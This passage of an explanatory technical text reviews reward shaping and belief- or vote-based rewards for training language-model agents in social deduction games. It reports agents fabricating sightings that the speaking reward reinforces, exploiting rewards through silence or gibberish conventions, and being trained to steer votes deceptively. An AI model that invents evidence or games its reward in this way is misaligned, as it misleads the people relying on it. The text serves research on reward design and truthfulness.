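The alternative is to reward Red for all change since Red's previous reward, whoever caused it. The first reward is still 0.6. The second covers both Purple's denial and Red's reply, so it is 1.6 − 1.6 = 0. Red has then received 0.6 for a net rise of 0.6, and the closing reward of −1.6 brings the total to −1.0 again. If others speak after Red's last message, the closing reward is still −1.6, because the value was 1.6 when Red was last rewarded.

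This restores the guarantee but makes the feedback harder to learn from. Red's second message undid all the damage from the denial but received a reward of 0, while a useless message at the same point would have received −0.6. Red can learn that its message was 0.6 better only by comparing many games. A designer therefore has to choose between a reward that singles out one speaker's effect and one that can't change the best policy.

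In multi-agent research, the *difference reward* isolates one agent's contribution to the performance of the whole group. In *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues compare its strengths with those of potential-based shaping. Both can improve what a group learns. Shaping has the stronger guarantee but needs knowledge of the particular task.

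### Listeners who learn

So far the potential of a given transcript has been fixed. If the listeners are also being trained, the same accusation might raise the summed belief to 1.6 today but only to 1.3 next week, after they have learned to be more sceptical.

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the guarantee survives if each potential keeps the value it had when the agent visited the state:

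$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s',t') - \Phi(s,t)$$

Here t is the time at which the agent reached the old state and t′ the time at which it reached the new one. The terms cancel as before, because the value added in one intermediate reward is subtracted in the next. The potential never has to converge, although some earlier work had assumed that it must do so before the agent could.

In practice, this means storing each reading. Suppose the sum is 1.6 after Red's first message, and a training update then changes the listeners mid-game. If Red's next message brings the sum to 1.5, the correct reward is 1.5 − 1.6 = −0.1. If the code instead recomputes the old sum with the updated listeners and gets 1.3, the reward is 1.5 − 1.3 = +0.2, and 0.3 remains uncancelled. Updating listeners only between games avoids this error, but a listener model whose answers vary slightly between queries can cause the same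 mismatch, so it is better to read the belief once and use that number in both rewards.

Devlin and Kudenko tested the result on a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. The agent got −1 per step and +100 at the goal. Each time the agent entered a square, that square received a new random potential between 0 and 50, so the shaping carried no information. In a second version, the potentials tended to be higher farther from the goal. Over 100 repeats of 1,000 episodes, agents in both versions still learned the 41-step route, though they took longer than agents without shaping.

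The proof allows the potential to change, but the game itself can change too. If the listeners are also learning, their votes will change, and a message that used to win may stop winning. "The best policy" then needs a different definition.

### What survives when everyone learns

When several agents learn at once, the best policy for each depends on what the others do. Researchers therefore look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based shaping neither removes nor adds Nash equilibria, however many of the agents receive it. As in the single-agent case, shaping subtracts a constant from an agent's return when the other agents' policies are fixed, so the agent's best responses stay the same.

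Grześ reports that Lu and colleagues independently proved that this holds even if each agent has its own potential. In the five-player game, the crewmates could use the summed belief as their potential, and Purple could use the negative of that sum.

However, a game can have several equilibria, and shaping can change which one the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko showed this in a two-player coordination game. The first player can choose a safe branch with a reward of 9. On the other branch, each player picks one of two actions, and they get +10 if they match and −10 if they don't. Playing safe is an equilibrium, and so is matching on either action. Failing to match is not, because the first player would do better on the safe branch.

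Each experiment trained a pair of agents for 100,000 episodes and was repeated 100 times. Without shaping, 72% of pairs ended up matching. The share rose to 100% with a potential that was highest for a match and fell to zero with one that was highest for a mismatch, although those pairs settled on the safe branch rather than the mismatch that the potential encouraged. A final group received plain bonuses without the potential-based form, including 30 for arriving at a mismatch, and learned to mismatch.

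So the theorem ensured that the agents didn't learn something that made no sense in the original game, but shaping still led them to a worse result than they would have reached without it. The end condition also matters. Grześ considers a version of the game that stops as soon as the players have matched or mismatched. If the mismatch then keeps a potential of 25, its total value becomes 15, more than the 10 for matching, and a new equilibrium appears.

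The 2012 paper returned to this game, with a safe reward of 5 and different training settings, and gave each player random potentials. Fewer than 10% of the unshaped pairs learned to match. Pairs with random potentials did so more often, although the potentials contained no useful information, because the noise changed which actions they tried early on. This is a reason to include a control group with a random potential when shaping several learning agents. Otherwise a gain from altered exploration may be mistaken for evidence that the signal was informative.

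Conversation games have a bad equilibrium in which speakers say nothing informative and listeners ignore everything they hear. Neither side gains by changing its behavior alone. The Among Us crewmates trained on wins and losses ended up in a similar state, voting for every player with equal probability. Potential-based shaping doesn't remove this equilibrium. It may make training less likely to end there, but only experiments can show whether it does.

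### Potentials as first guesses

The theorem guarantees that shaping won't change the best policy, but not that the agent will find it sooner. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* makes it easier to see when a potential helps.

The result concerns algorithms such as Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values for every action in every state. After each action, Q-learning adds the reward to the discounted value of the best action in the new state, and moves its old estimate a fraction of the way towards that sum. Suppose one learner starts with zeros in its table and receives potential-based rewards, while a second receives no shaping but starts with every entry for each state s set to Φ(s). Wiewiora proved that, given the same experiences, the two learners change their estimates by the same amounts.

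One update with numbers from the game shows why. Red's message takes the potential from 1.0 to 1.6, the outcome reward is still zero, and the learner moves a tenth of the way. The shaped learner raises its estimate from 0 to 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The other learner starts at 1.0, finds that the new state is worth 1.6, and moves to 1.06. Both estimates have risen by 0.06. The two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so agents that choose by comparing actions behave identically. (Devlin and Kudenko showed that this equivalence fails once the potential changes during training, because a starting value can't anticipate later changes.)

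A potential is therefore a first guess at the return from each state, and the ideal guess would be the best achievable return. The expected shaped value would then be zero for the best action and negative for any other, so the agent would only need to look one step ahead. Designers don't have that function, and Canonaco and colleagues describe choosing a good potential as still an open challenge.

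Summed belief is a mediocre guess by this standard. In the example with the lopsided discussion, a sum of 2.2 led to a loss and a sum of 1.8 to a win. The expected outcome reward 2p − 1, where p is the estimated probability that the crewmates will win, would be closer to the ideal. A designer could estimate p by training a model on the transcripts and results of finished games, although that requires enough won and lost games.

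### When the guarantee removes the benefit

The cancellation that makes shaping safe can also make it useless with some training algorithms. GRPO learns nothing from a group of eight games that the crewmates all lose, even with correct potential-based shaping. Each game totals −1 for the loss and −1.0 for the shaping, so all eight score −2.0, including any in which Red nearly persuaded everyone, and every advantage is zero. To get a signal from these games, the designer has to either leave out the final shaping reward, which gives up the guarantee that the best policy stays unchanged, or use an algorithm that evaluates messages before the game ends.

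PPO can do the latter to the extent that it relies on its value function. Early in training, this network hasn't learned to predict the closing deduction, so it predicts about zero, and a message that raises the potential from 1.0 to 1.6 gets immediate credit of 0.6. Later, the network learns to predict that the remaining shaping rewards total −1.6 from the new state and −1.0 from the old one. The credit from shaping then becomes 0.6 − 1.6 + 1.0 = 0, which leaves only the credit for the message's effect on the outcome. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, likewise states that potential-based shaping doesn't change an action's true advantage. The potential can speed up learning only while the value estimates are still poor.

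Grześ found something similar in R-max, an algorithm that plans with a model it builds of its environment and assumes unexplored states have the maximum value. If the potential is zero in unexplored states, planning cancels the effect of the potential in all other states, and R-max explores exactly as it would without shaping, however informative the potential is. To guide exploration, the designer has to give more promising unexplored states a higher potential. Grześ proved that this is safe for R-max as long as those potentials aren't negative.

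Stopping training early raises a different problem. Shaping subtracts the same constant from every policy's return, so a policy that falls 0.05 short of the best shaped return also falls 0.05 short of the best original return. The course notes point out that shaping preserves near-optimality in this sense. But nobody can compute the best return for a language model in a five-player argument, so nobody knows how far short a trained crewmate falls. If training stops while the value function still underestimates the deduction at the end of the game, the crewmate has mostly learned to raise beliefs by whatever means worked, and the theorem doesn't cover what it will do.

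This kind of shaping also does not improve on the outcome reward. If made-up sightings of Purple win more votes than honest reports, lying remains the best policy after shaping.

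## Rewarding a message for the beliefs it changes

A designer can reward an agent simply for having an effect on others. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2019), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, compared what another agent was about to do with what it would have done on average if the first agent had acted differently. The reward for agent k is

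$$c_t^k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\,p(a_t^j \mid a_t^k, s_t^j)\;\|\;p(a_t^j \mid s_t^j)\,\right]$$

where j runs over the other agents, a is an action, s is what an agent observes, and D_KL is the KL divergence, the same measure as in the KL penalty. The first distribution holds the probabilities of j's actions given what k did. To get the second, the training program swaps in other actions that k could have taken, computes j's probabilities after each, and averages them, with more weight on the actions k was likelier to take. If j would behave the same whatever k did, k earns nothing. The version for conversation puts k's latest message in place of its action.

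In the five-player game, suppose Red makes a vague remark nine times out of ten, which leaves Blue's vote spread evenly over the four suspects. One time in ten, Red reports Purple, which raises Blue's probability of voting for Purple to 0.70 and lowers the other three to 0.10 each. Averaged over both messages, Blue votes for Purple with probability 0.295. The report earns Red about 0.35 for its effect on Blue, and the vague remark earns about 0.005. But if Red had instead used that one time in ten to falsely accuse Green, and had moved Blue just as far, the accusation would have earned the same 0.35. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) also points out that an agent earns the influence reward whether or not the effect benefits anyone.

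### Why influence led to cooperation

Jaques and colleagues tested the influence reward in two games for five agents, who get +1 for every apple they collect. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and an agent can't pick apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, so greedy picking ruins the supply for everyone. The scores below are the group's total reward at the end of training, excluding the influence reward.

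| Training | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm (A3C), outcome reward only | 89 | 485 |
| Earlier method that penalises unequal rewards | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence estimated with a learned model of the other agents | 392 | 588 |

Every version of the influence reward beat the standard algorithm, but only three of the six results beat the earlier method. Unlike the influence reward, though, the earlier method needs each agent to see the others' rewards.

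In one Cleanup run, an agent trained to influence others moved only when it was going after an apple. A neighbour that couldn't see the apples could therefore tell from its movement that one had appeared. The reward had produced a signal that was useful to the neighbour, although the formula doesn't require signals to be useful.

In the version with messages, each agent could send one of a few symbols at every step, and the influence reward went only to the part of the network that chose the symbols. In Cleanup, the best setting gave that part no outcome reward. Agents that could send the same symbols but got no influence reward showed almost no sign of using them to coordinate.

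Jaques and colleagues argue that influence through messages has to be helpful, because the listeners could ignore the symbols and chose their actions only for the outcome reward. A symbol could keep changing their behaviour only if it helped them get apples. Consistent with this, agents that responded more to messages tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Jaques and colleagues add that the agents met repeatedly, so a liar would have lost its influence over time, and that the argument may not hold in a single encounter.

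A language model playing the listener may lack that protection. If it isn't learning from its own results, it will keep responding to the kinds of messages that changed its beliefs at the start, whether or not they are helpful.

The benefit may also depend on tuning. Jaques and colleagues searched over many training settings for each method and reported the best. *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a master's thesis from Utrecht University, tried a related reward in the same two games with PPO and found no conclusive effect, but its author did not tune the settings.

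### Paying for movement towards the true answer

In *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) added one bias to training for informative signalling and another for responsive listening. These were meant to help agents out of the state in which nobody says anything informative and nobody listens. Sarkar and colleagues similarly separated signalling from listening in their Among Us experiments, but tied both to the impostor's identity.

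Both halves use the surveys of the crewmates' beliefs taken before the discussion and after each message. The answers don't enter the discussion or affect the game.

For listening, each survey is a small lesson with a known right answer. If q is a vote for the true impostor and τ is everything the crewmate has seen and heard so far, the *listening loss* is

$$L = -\log \pi(q \mid \tau)$$

Training lowers this loss. A crewmate who puts 0.25 on Purple has a loss of 1.39, and one who puts 0.70 has a loss of 0.36. This is ordinary supervised learning, so the crewmate doesn't have to find the right answer by trial and error. The same training applies to the survey before the discussion, where a crewmate who witnessed a killing should already be nearly certain.

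There is no such right answer for what to say, so speaking needs a reward. Sarkar and colleagues add up the beliefs of all living crewmates in the true impostor,

$$B_t = \sum_{k} \pi^k(q \mid \tau_t^k)$$

and pay a crewmate who has just spoken the change since the previous survey, B_t − B_t′.

Suppose Red has seen Purple leave the engine room and starts with a belief of 0.80, while the other three crewmates start at 0.25 each, for a sum of 1.55. Red's report raises Blue to 0.70 and Green and Yellow to 0.40 each. Red stays at 0.80, so the sum rises to 2.30 and Red receives a reward of 0.75. This is three times the 0.25 Red would get for the change in the listeners' average belief. A designer who switches from an average to a sum therefore has to reconsider the weight λ and expect smaller rewards late in the game, when fewer crewmates are alive to be convinced.

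The impostor's reward is the same quantity with the sign reversed. If Purple's counter-accusation lowers Green's and Yellow's beliefs that Purple is the impostor from 0.40 to 0.15 each and leaves Blue's unchanged, the sum falls by 0.50 and Purple receives a reward of 0.50.

Unlike the influence reward, this reward depends on whether a message moves listeners' beliefs toward or away from the real impostor. If Red falsely accuses Green and Blue's belief that Purple is the impostor drops from 0.25 to 0.10, this lowers Red's reward by 0.15, however strongly the message changes Blue's vote. The reward also takes less computation, since the program surveys each crewmate once per message and doesn't have to rerun the listeners on alternative messages from Red. However, Red gets the credit or blame for any change between two surveys, including random variation in a listener's answers. The reward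 also isn't potential-based, because a crewmate can earn the same increase again after the impostor has talked the others out of it. Players have little room to exploit this, since each sends only two messages per discussion.

### The experiment and its results

The crewmates were copies of RWKV, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. RWKV is a recurrent network, so producing each new token takes the same time and memory however long the game has lasted. This mattered because a game often contained tens of thousands of tokens per player. Every training game had four crewmates and one impostor, but the room layout and number of chores varied. Messages could be at most 20 tokens long. Sarkar and colleagues trained each version with PPO three times, using different random seeds.

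In the main comparison, the impostor and one of the crewmates used a model trained only with the listening loss. Without further training, neither the 1.5-billion-parameter RWKV nor a 7-billion-parameter version won 20% of its games as crewmates. Training on the game's own rewards helped a lot, and adding the listening loss again raised the win rate dramatically. Adding the speaking reward on top brought a relatively small further gain. The full method won about twice as often as training on the game's rewards alone. (The paper says "twice"; Sarkar and colleagues put it at "nearly doubling" on their conference poster.)

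Most of the improvement therefore came from listening. The listening loss alone raised the small model's accuracy at naming the impostor from 0.20 to 0.62, and the 7-billion-parameter model did only slightly better, at 0.65. Crewmates without a speaking reward also produced coherent messages and often shared their suspicions, so better listeners could benefit from discussion even before the speakers were trained to persuade. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) later found similarly, in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, that training improved the inference of hidden roles more reliably than the ability to influence votes.

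Even the small gain from the speaking reward is hard to interpret, because the version with it used a weight of 3.0 on the listening loss and the version without it used 0.1. Sarkar and colleagues chose these values because the weight strongly affected the stability of training, but the thirtyfold difference could account for some or all of the gain. Isolating the effect of the speaking reward would require training both versions at the same listening weight, or tuning that weight separately for each and reporting results across the whole range.

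The win rate is also an indirect measure of discussion, because crewmates can win by finishing their chores without identifying anybody. Every version won less often when each crewmate had more chores and more often when there were more crewmates, partly because a larger group could survive a wrong vote. The methods ranked in broadly the same order across these settings, including some that the models had not been trained on.

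The messages changed in a way that fits the reward. The untrained model rambled and invented a wider story around the game. Crewmates trained with the full method accused players directly and described movements, for example by saying that Green was leaving the room where the body lay.

A fixed impostor is an easy opponent, so Sarkar and colleagues then trained impostors and crewmates in alternation for several rounds, each against the latest version of the other. The impostors learned to imitate the way crewmates talk and to accuse someone else when accused. This sometimes worked, particularly on crewmates who had seen nothing themselves. After a few rounds the crewmates' win rate settled between 0.51 and 0.56, depending on the seed, so they had evidently learned more than how to beat one naive impostor. These results don't show how they would do against people or against an impostor built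 on a much larger model.

### Silence, gibberish and stray actions

When all four crewmates learned at once, they sometimes produced only a line break on their turns, so the impostor was the only player who spoke, and everyone voted for it. In other runs, the crewmates stayed in the starting room and voted out whoever left. Both conventions gave nearly perfect win rates in the first round of self-play, but they would fail as soon as the impostor learned to keep quiet or stay in the starting room.

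The speaking reward would not have discouraged the silence. If the crewmates share the convention and Red says nothing, Blue, Green and Yellow can rule Red out. Each of them then has three suspects instead of four, so their belief that Purple is the imposter rises from 0.25 to 0.33. Red earns 0.25 for a blank message.

Sarkar and colleagues solved this by freezing one crewmate, so that it used the model trained only with the listening loss throughout training. Suppose Green is the frozen one. Green keeps talking, so a rule of voting for whoever speaks now points to both Green and Purple. A blank message also has no agreed meaning for Green, so Red can raise Green's belief only with a message that Green can already interpret. Freezing a crewmate also works against any other private code the learning agents might develop, as long as the frozen crewmate doesn't share it.

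However, a single frozen listener may have quirks that the other players can learn to exploit. In a sample game on the project page, a crewmate names two players as not the impostor, then votes for one of them. Sarkar and colleagues take this as a sign that just mentioning a player raises suspicion, even when the message defends that player. If so, Red could earn a reward for saying Purple's name in almost any sentence. Using several frozen partners built on different models would make such a quirk less rewarding to exploit, though Sarkar and colleagues didn't try this in their Among Us experiments.

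The second failure was that the model drifted out of English when the KL penalty was too weak. The final experiments used a penalty strength of 0.05. If the original model would produce some token once in 100,000 times and the trained model produces it half the time, the penalty for that token is 0.05 × ln(50,000), or about 0.54. The penalty for a full message of twenty such tokens is about 11, far more than the 0.75 that Red earned for a very persuasive report, so gibberish is no longer worthwhile even if it sways the listeners.

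The game's design caused a related problem. Moving, killing and reporting a body each had their own special token. As the models learned to choose these tokens while playing, they also became more likely to produce them during discussions, where the tokens made no sense. The best remedy was an extra loss that trained the model to predict the game's next description of its surroundings, which gave it continued practice with ordinary text. This loss also made the crewmates' messages resemble those descriptions. The resemblance helps other players understand a message, but it may also make an invented sighting sound just like a real one.

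### Sightings that never happened

The crewmates often made up evidence. In one sample game, Yellow has found Purple's body in one room, and Green announces that Red killed Blue in another. Blue, who is alive, speaks next and says that Red is the impostor, without correcting Green. The others vote Red out, and the crewmates win because Red was the impostor.

Sarkar and colleagues say it is unclear whether such statements arise only because small models recall information imprecisely, or whether larger models would make them too. Either way, the speaking reward reinforces these statements because it depends only on the change in belief.

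The KL penalty can't prevent this, because it measures how unusual the wording is, and a false sighting is written in plain English. If training makes the name "Red" three times as likely at the point where the sentence names a suspect, the extra penalty is 0.05 × ln 3, or about 0.05. The penalty would be similar for a true sighting in the same words.

The frozen crewmate doesn't prevent lying either. It stops the others from agreeing on a private meaning, but a lie uses words with their ordinary meaning. The frozen crewmate can compare a claim only with what it has seen, and since it isn't learning, it can't become more sceptical after being misled.

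The listening loss rewards crewmates who are still learning for believing an unsupported claim whenever it names the true impostor. Suppose Purple is the impostor and Yellow hears an invented sighting of Purple. If Yellow believes it and raises the probability that Purple is the impostor from 0.25 to 0.70, the loss falls from 1.39 to 0.36. If Yellow notices that the speaker was nowhere near the engine room and stays at 0.25, the loss stays at 1.39. Believing the claim gives the lower loss because its conclusion is right, even though its evidence is false. False accusations by the impostor work against this, but they teach listeners to distrust accusations that turn out to be wrong, not accusations made without evidence.

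Larger models have a similar weakness. In *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how each of 1,224 messages from games of Werewolf changed a listener's suspicions. In Werewolf, a few hidden wolves try to pass as villagers. The listeners were 40 configurations of openly available models with 1 to 120 billion parameters, all on the villagers' side. They first rated a player from −3 (surely a villager) to +3 (surely a wolf), then reported on a scale of the same length how much the message had changed their suspicion.

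A direct accusation from a villager moved listeners 0.98 towards suspecting the accused player on average, and one from a wolf moved them 0.74. When the listener already trusted the accuser, accusations from villagers and wolves had about the same effect, at 0.94 and 0.96. Models with at least 30 billion parameters resisted a wolf's accusation only when they already distrusted the wolf, in which case they moved 0.12 away from suspecting the accused player.

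Wording also mattered. When a villager voiced a suspicion instead of making a flat accusation, the average shift was 0.49, about half as large. A speaker rewarded for shifting beliefs would therefore do better to sound certain than to report its doubts accurately. The result comes from reading finished games, without any training, and Yang and colleagues didn't test the leading closed models. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested 18 models in *Among Us*, including some closed ones, and found that models trained with reinforcement learning were much better at producing deception than at detecting it. Better models may thus make the invented evidence more convincing without making listeners correspondingly harder to fool.

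Sarkar and colleagues consider the behaviour potentially dangerous outside a game and call training for truthfulness an important next step. Their method has no term for truthfulness. The reward uses the impostor's identity but not the game's record of where each player was.

### Knowing the answer in advance

Both the listening loss and the speaking reward contain q, the vote for the true impostor, so the designer must know who the impostor is in every training case. The crewmates don't need this information after training. The influence reward works without q, but it rewards influence in any direction.

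Past events with a settled outcome and puzzles with a known solution could supply such answers. The answer also has to be one of a fixed list of options, because the program measures a listener's belief as the probability that the listener chooses that option. "Who is the impostor?" fits this format, but somebody would have to reduce "What should we do about the sabotage?" to a few choices and decide beforehand which is right. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge that the question depends on the task, and suggest letting agents learn for themselves which facts are worth predicting.

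A wrong impostor label does more damage than a missing one. If Green were wrongly labeled as the impostor in the training data, Red's accurate report about Purple would lower the listeners' belief that Green is the impostor and so reduce Red's reward, and the listening loss would train the other players to disregard the report. The same would happen if a designer replaced a missing label with a majority opinion or another model's best guess. The speaker would then learn to persuade listeners of that answer.

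The listeners must also be models whose output probabilities the designer can read. A person has no such output, so the designer would have to interrupt the conversation after every message to ask how sure the person is, which would itself affect their beliefs, or infer those beliefs from what the person says and does next.

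## Rewarding a message for the votes and replies that follow

A designer who can't read a listener's beliefs can still see what the listener does next. Votes, approvals and replies appear in the transcript whether the listener is a person, an open model or a commercial model that hides its probabilities. These actions are also closer to the outcome than beliefs are.

But votes are noisy. Suppose each listener votes at random, with probabilities equal to its beliefs. Red's report about the engine room raises Blue's probability of voting for Purple from 0.25 to 0.70, and Green's and Yellow's from 0.25 to 0.40. A reward equal to the total increase in these probabilities is always 0.75. If the designer instead collects one vote from each listener before the report and one after it, and rewards the change in the number of votes for Purple, the reward still averages 0.75, but its standard deviation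 is about 1.1. It is zero or negative in about two games out of five.

Votes also usually come late, after all ten messages, and by then Purple's denial may have undone the effect of Red's report. If the players vote against Purple, we can't tell from the vote whether Red or Blue persuaded the others.

An early design avoided this problem by scoring only the agent's own actions. *Enhance Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Game Werewolf* (2024) gave a villager +2 for winning and −2 for losing, plus +2 for voting for a werewolf and +2 for correctly naming one in a speech. A villager who lost after one correct vote and one correct accusation therefore got +2, as much as a villager who won without doing either.

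Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent KTO*, labelled players' speeches using the other players' reactions. They assumed that a player whom the others voted out had probably given a poor speech. These labels suit KTO, a training method that needs each response marked only as acceptable or unacceptable, whereas DPO needs pairs of responses to compare. Their 72-billion-parameter model won 61% of its tournament games on average, against 55% for a model of the same size trained only to imitate expert players. It also won 12 of 20 games against experienced people. Votes were only one source of labels, alongside strategy rules and fact checks by models such as GPT-4o. Votes alone would be a poor guide to helpfulness, since a villager can avoid them by saying nothing of interest.

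### Training on wins and losses alone

Rewarding votes is worth the effort only if rewarding wins isn't enough. Zhang and colleagues tested whether it is enough in six games with hidden roles or hidden information. In each game, the model being trained controlled one player, whose role varied, and fixed pretrained models controlled the others. The reward was 1 if the player's side achieved its objective and 0 otherwise.

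Training was unstable. In Werewolf, the average reward rose to 0.88 and then fell to 0.38. In Deception: Murder in Hong Kong, where players look for a culprit from sparse clues, it reached 0.75 and ended at 0.50. One Night Werewolf, a version with one discussion and one vote, finished about where it started, and Spyfall improved only modestly. In Avalon, the reward rose from 0.23 to 0.39 but averaged only 0.25 over the run. Zhang and colleagues consider Secret Hitler the clearest success, with a final reward of 0.63. However, the average there was 0.61, so the agent may have been able to win often from the start.

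The Assassin role in Avalon was an exception. In this game, a good team tries to complete missions that a hidden evil team tries to sabotage. A good player called Merlin knows who is evil, and if the good team completes its missions, the evil team's Assassin can still win by identifying Merlin. When Zhang and colleagues kept the model in the Assassin's role throughout training, its reward rose steadily, with no extra reward for identifying Merlin. When they trained it only as Merlin, an ordinary good player or an ordinary evil player, the reward remained noisy. The Assassin's messages also became much shorter, as the model learned to agree briefly with whatever the others said and focus on the final guess. So an outcome reward can work well when the outcome depends largely on one decision by the agent.

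Rewarding players mainly for winning can also work with enough support. In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had one 4-billion-parameter model play every role in Werewolf. Players on the winning side got 1 and the others 0, with a 25% reduction for anyone eliminated early. The werewolf team's win rate rose from about 55% to 72% when it used the trained model.

Since one side always wins a game of Werewolf, this reward reinforces bad messages whenever the winners play badly. Jiang and colleagues therefore started from a model trained to imitate human experts. GPT-5 checked every message for natural wording, some sign of reasoning and the right format, and messages that failed received no positive reward. They also stopped training early if too many messages failed. Without these measures, they report, the model easily learned to exploit the reward and produced little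 of value. The reward therefore depended on more than who won. GPT-5's verdict is an intermediate signal about the quality of a message, and the reduction for early elimination depends partly on how the others vote.

### Reading roles and steering votes

Zhang and colleagues went on to train two component skills separately. For role inference, the model read part of a game and named the hidden teams in Avalon or the wolves in Werewolf, and its reward was its accuracy. It gained most when it had more to read. In Werewolf, one model's score for naming the wolves rose from 0.42 to 0.53 after one day of discussion and from 0.34 to 0.75 after three. (The score, called F1, penalises both missed wolves and wrongly named villagers.)

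For vote steering, the model played the Minion in One Night Werewolf. The Minion knows who the werewolf is and wins if the werewolf escapes. The model picked a target other than the werewolf, and its reward depended on how many other players voted for that target and whether they avoided voting for the werewolf.

The table gives the improvement during training in percentage points and the results from a separate task in which the model tried to influence whether a team was approved in Avalon.

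| Model | Naming teams (Avalon) | Naming wolves (Werewolf) | Steering votes (One Night Werewolf) | Steering approval (Avalon) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23 | 19 | 11.8 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6 | 18 | 3.2 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8 | 11 | 2.1 | 10.6 |
| GLM-4-9B | 11 | 21 | 5.8 | 18.1 |
| DeepSeek-7B | unfinished | 9 | 28.7 | 16.3 |

Role inference improved in every completed run. Zhang and colleagues call DeepSeek's curve for Avalon a placeholder, because their first reward made the model worse at recognising good players and a new run was still under way. This is a reason to treat the preprint's other numbers as provisional too.

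Vote steering varied much more across models. The hit rate can also overstate influence, because a Minion that picks its own target can raise the rate by choosing someone the others already suspect. The share of players who didn't vote for the werewolf is a better measure, since a Minion can't raise it just by predicting the vote. That share rose by 36.5 points with DeepSeek-7B and 12.2 with Qwen2.5-7B, but by less than 4 with each of the other three models. The werewolf team's win rate rose by 48 points with DeepSeek-7B and by 4 to 17 with the others.

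The hit rate improved in all four repeated runs with Qwen2.5-7B, by 7.0 to 26.3 points. The model's messages also grew longer in every run, so it may have learned partly that longer messages sway these listeners. Length can't be the whole explanation, since DeepSeek-7B improved far more with only a moderate increase in length.

### Asking for the vote twice

Steering approval in Avalon was as learnable as role inference, with a gain of at least 10 points for every model. One likely reason is that the vote came straight after the message, with no other speaker in between. Each training episode went as follows:

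1. The model saw the state of the game, a proposed mission team and the result it should aim for, either approval or rejection.
2. The other players voted on the team without hearing from the model.
3. The model made one public statement.
4. The other players voted again.

The *follow shift* is the change in the share of other players who vote in the intended direction. If two of four players approve the team before the statement and three approve it afterwards, the shift is 0.75 − 0.50 = +0.25. Earlier influences on the players affect both votes, so the subtraction removes them. The follow shift rose along with the approval results.

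The reward depended mainly on whether the second vote went the intended way, with the shift as an additional signal. If three of the four players would have approved the team anyway, a harmless remark receives the main part of the reward without changing anyone's vote. To reward only influence, a designer should use only the shift.

Some of the shift may still be due to chance, because a language model may vote differently when asked the same question twice. A designer can measure this variation by having the listeners vote twice with no statement in between. This is harder with people, who remember their first vote and may stick to it.

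Comparing a message with silence has a subtler flaw, because it can reward an agent just for speaking. Suppose the listeners become a little more willing to approve a team once Red says anything. Every possible message from Red then earns the same small bonus. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) analyses this effect for methods that value an agent by deleting it. The bonus does not change the ranking of Red's possible messages, but it can differ between speakers and so distort comparisons between Red's reward and Blue's.

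When several players speak before a vote, the designer can estimate one message's effect by removing it and keeping the others. *SCoUT* (2026), a method for agents that learn to communicate, does this with a network that estimates the value of a listener's incoming messages with and without one sender's contribution. This can undervalue messages that overlap. If Red and Blue both report Purple, and either report alone would have convinced Green, removing just one doesn't change Green's vote, so neither speaker gets credit for it.

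Removing a message from the middle of a discussion also means replaying everything that came after it. In the five-player game, removing each of the ten messages in turn requires 45 new messages and 50 new votes per game. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, found only one method among those it covers that estimates the value of individual messages this way, and notes that the computation required grows with the length of the conversation and the number of messages. The Avalon task avoids replaying later messages because nobody speaks between the statement and the second vote.

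### Combining the rewards in full games

An agent that can steer votes but can't tell who is guilty may steer them against an innocent player. Zhang and colleagues looked for this effect in Werewolf without any training, by varying the villagers' instructions. They told the villagers to state their beliefs about the hidden roles, to plan how to influence the others, or to do both. The table shows how often the villagers won.

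| Model | Neither | Roles only | Influence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24% | 32% | 33% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15% | 16% | 17% | 23% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21% | 30% | 12% | 34% |
| GLM-4-9B | 19% | 21% | 21.5% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 14% | 18% | 16% | 19% |

With Qwen3-4B, planning influence alone cut the win rate from 21% to 12%, while doing both raised it to 34%. The drop fits the idea that persuasion without knowledge is harmful, but it appeared in only one of five models. If each figure comes from 100 games, the drop is also only about 1.7 standard errors. The evidence for doing both is stronger, since it worked best for every model.

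For training in full games, Zhang and colleagues combined the two skills in one reward:

$$R = \lambda_{\text{read}} R_{\text{read}} + \lambda_{\text{inf}} R_{\text{inf}} + \lambda_{\text{aux}} R_{\text{aux}} - \lambda_{\text{fmt}} P_{\text{fmt}} - \lambda_{\text{leak}} P_{\text{leak}}$$

R_read is the average accuracy of the agent's stated beliefs about hidden roles. R_inf measures how far the other players' later actions moved towards the result the agent said it wanted. R_aux covers helpful events such as eliminating an opponent or protecting a teammate. The two penalties apply to badly formatted answers and to revealing secret information in public. Winning the game is not part of the reward.

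One model played every role on the side being trained, against fixed opponents. In six-player Werewolf, its win rate rose from about 0.25 to nearly 1.0. In nine-player Werewolf, the rate rose from about 0.10 to between 0.95 and 1.00, although role inference stopped improving steadily partway through. In Avalon, the rate rose from almost zero to between 0.65 and 0.75.

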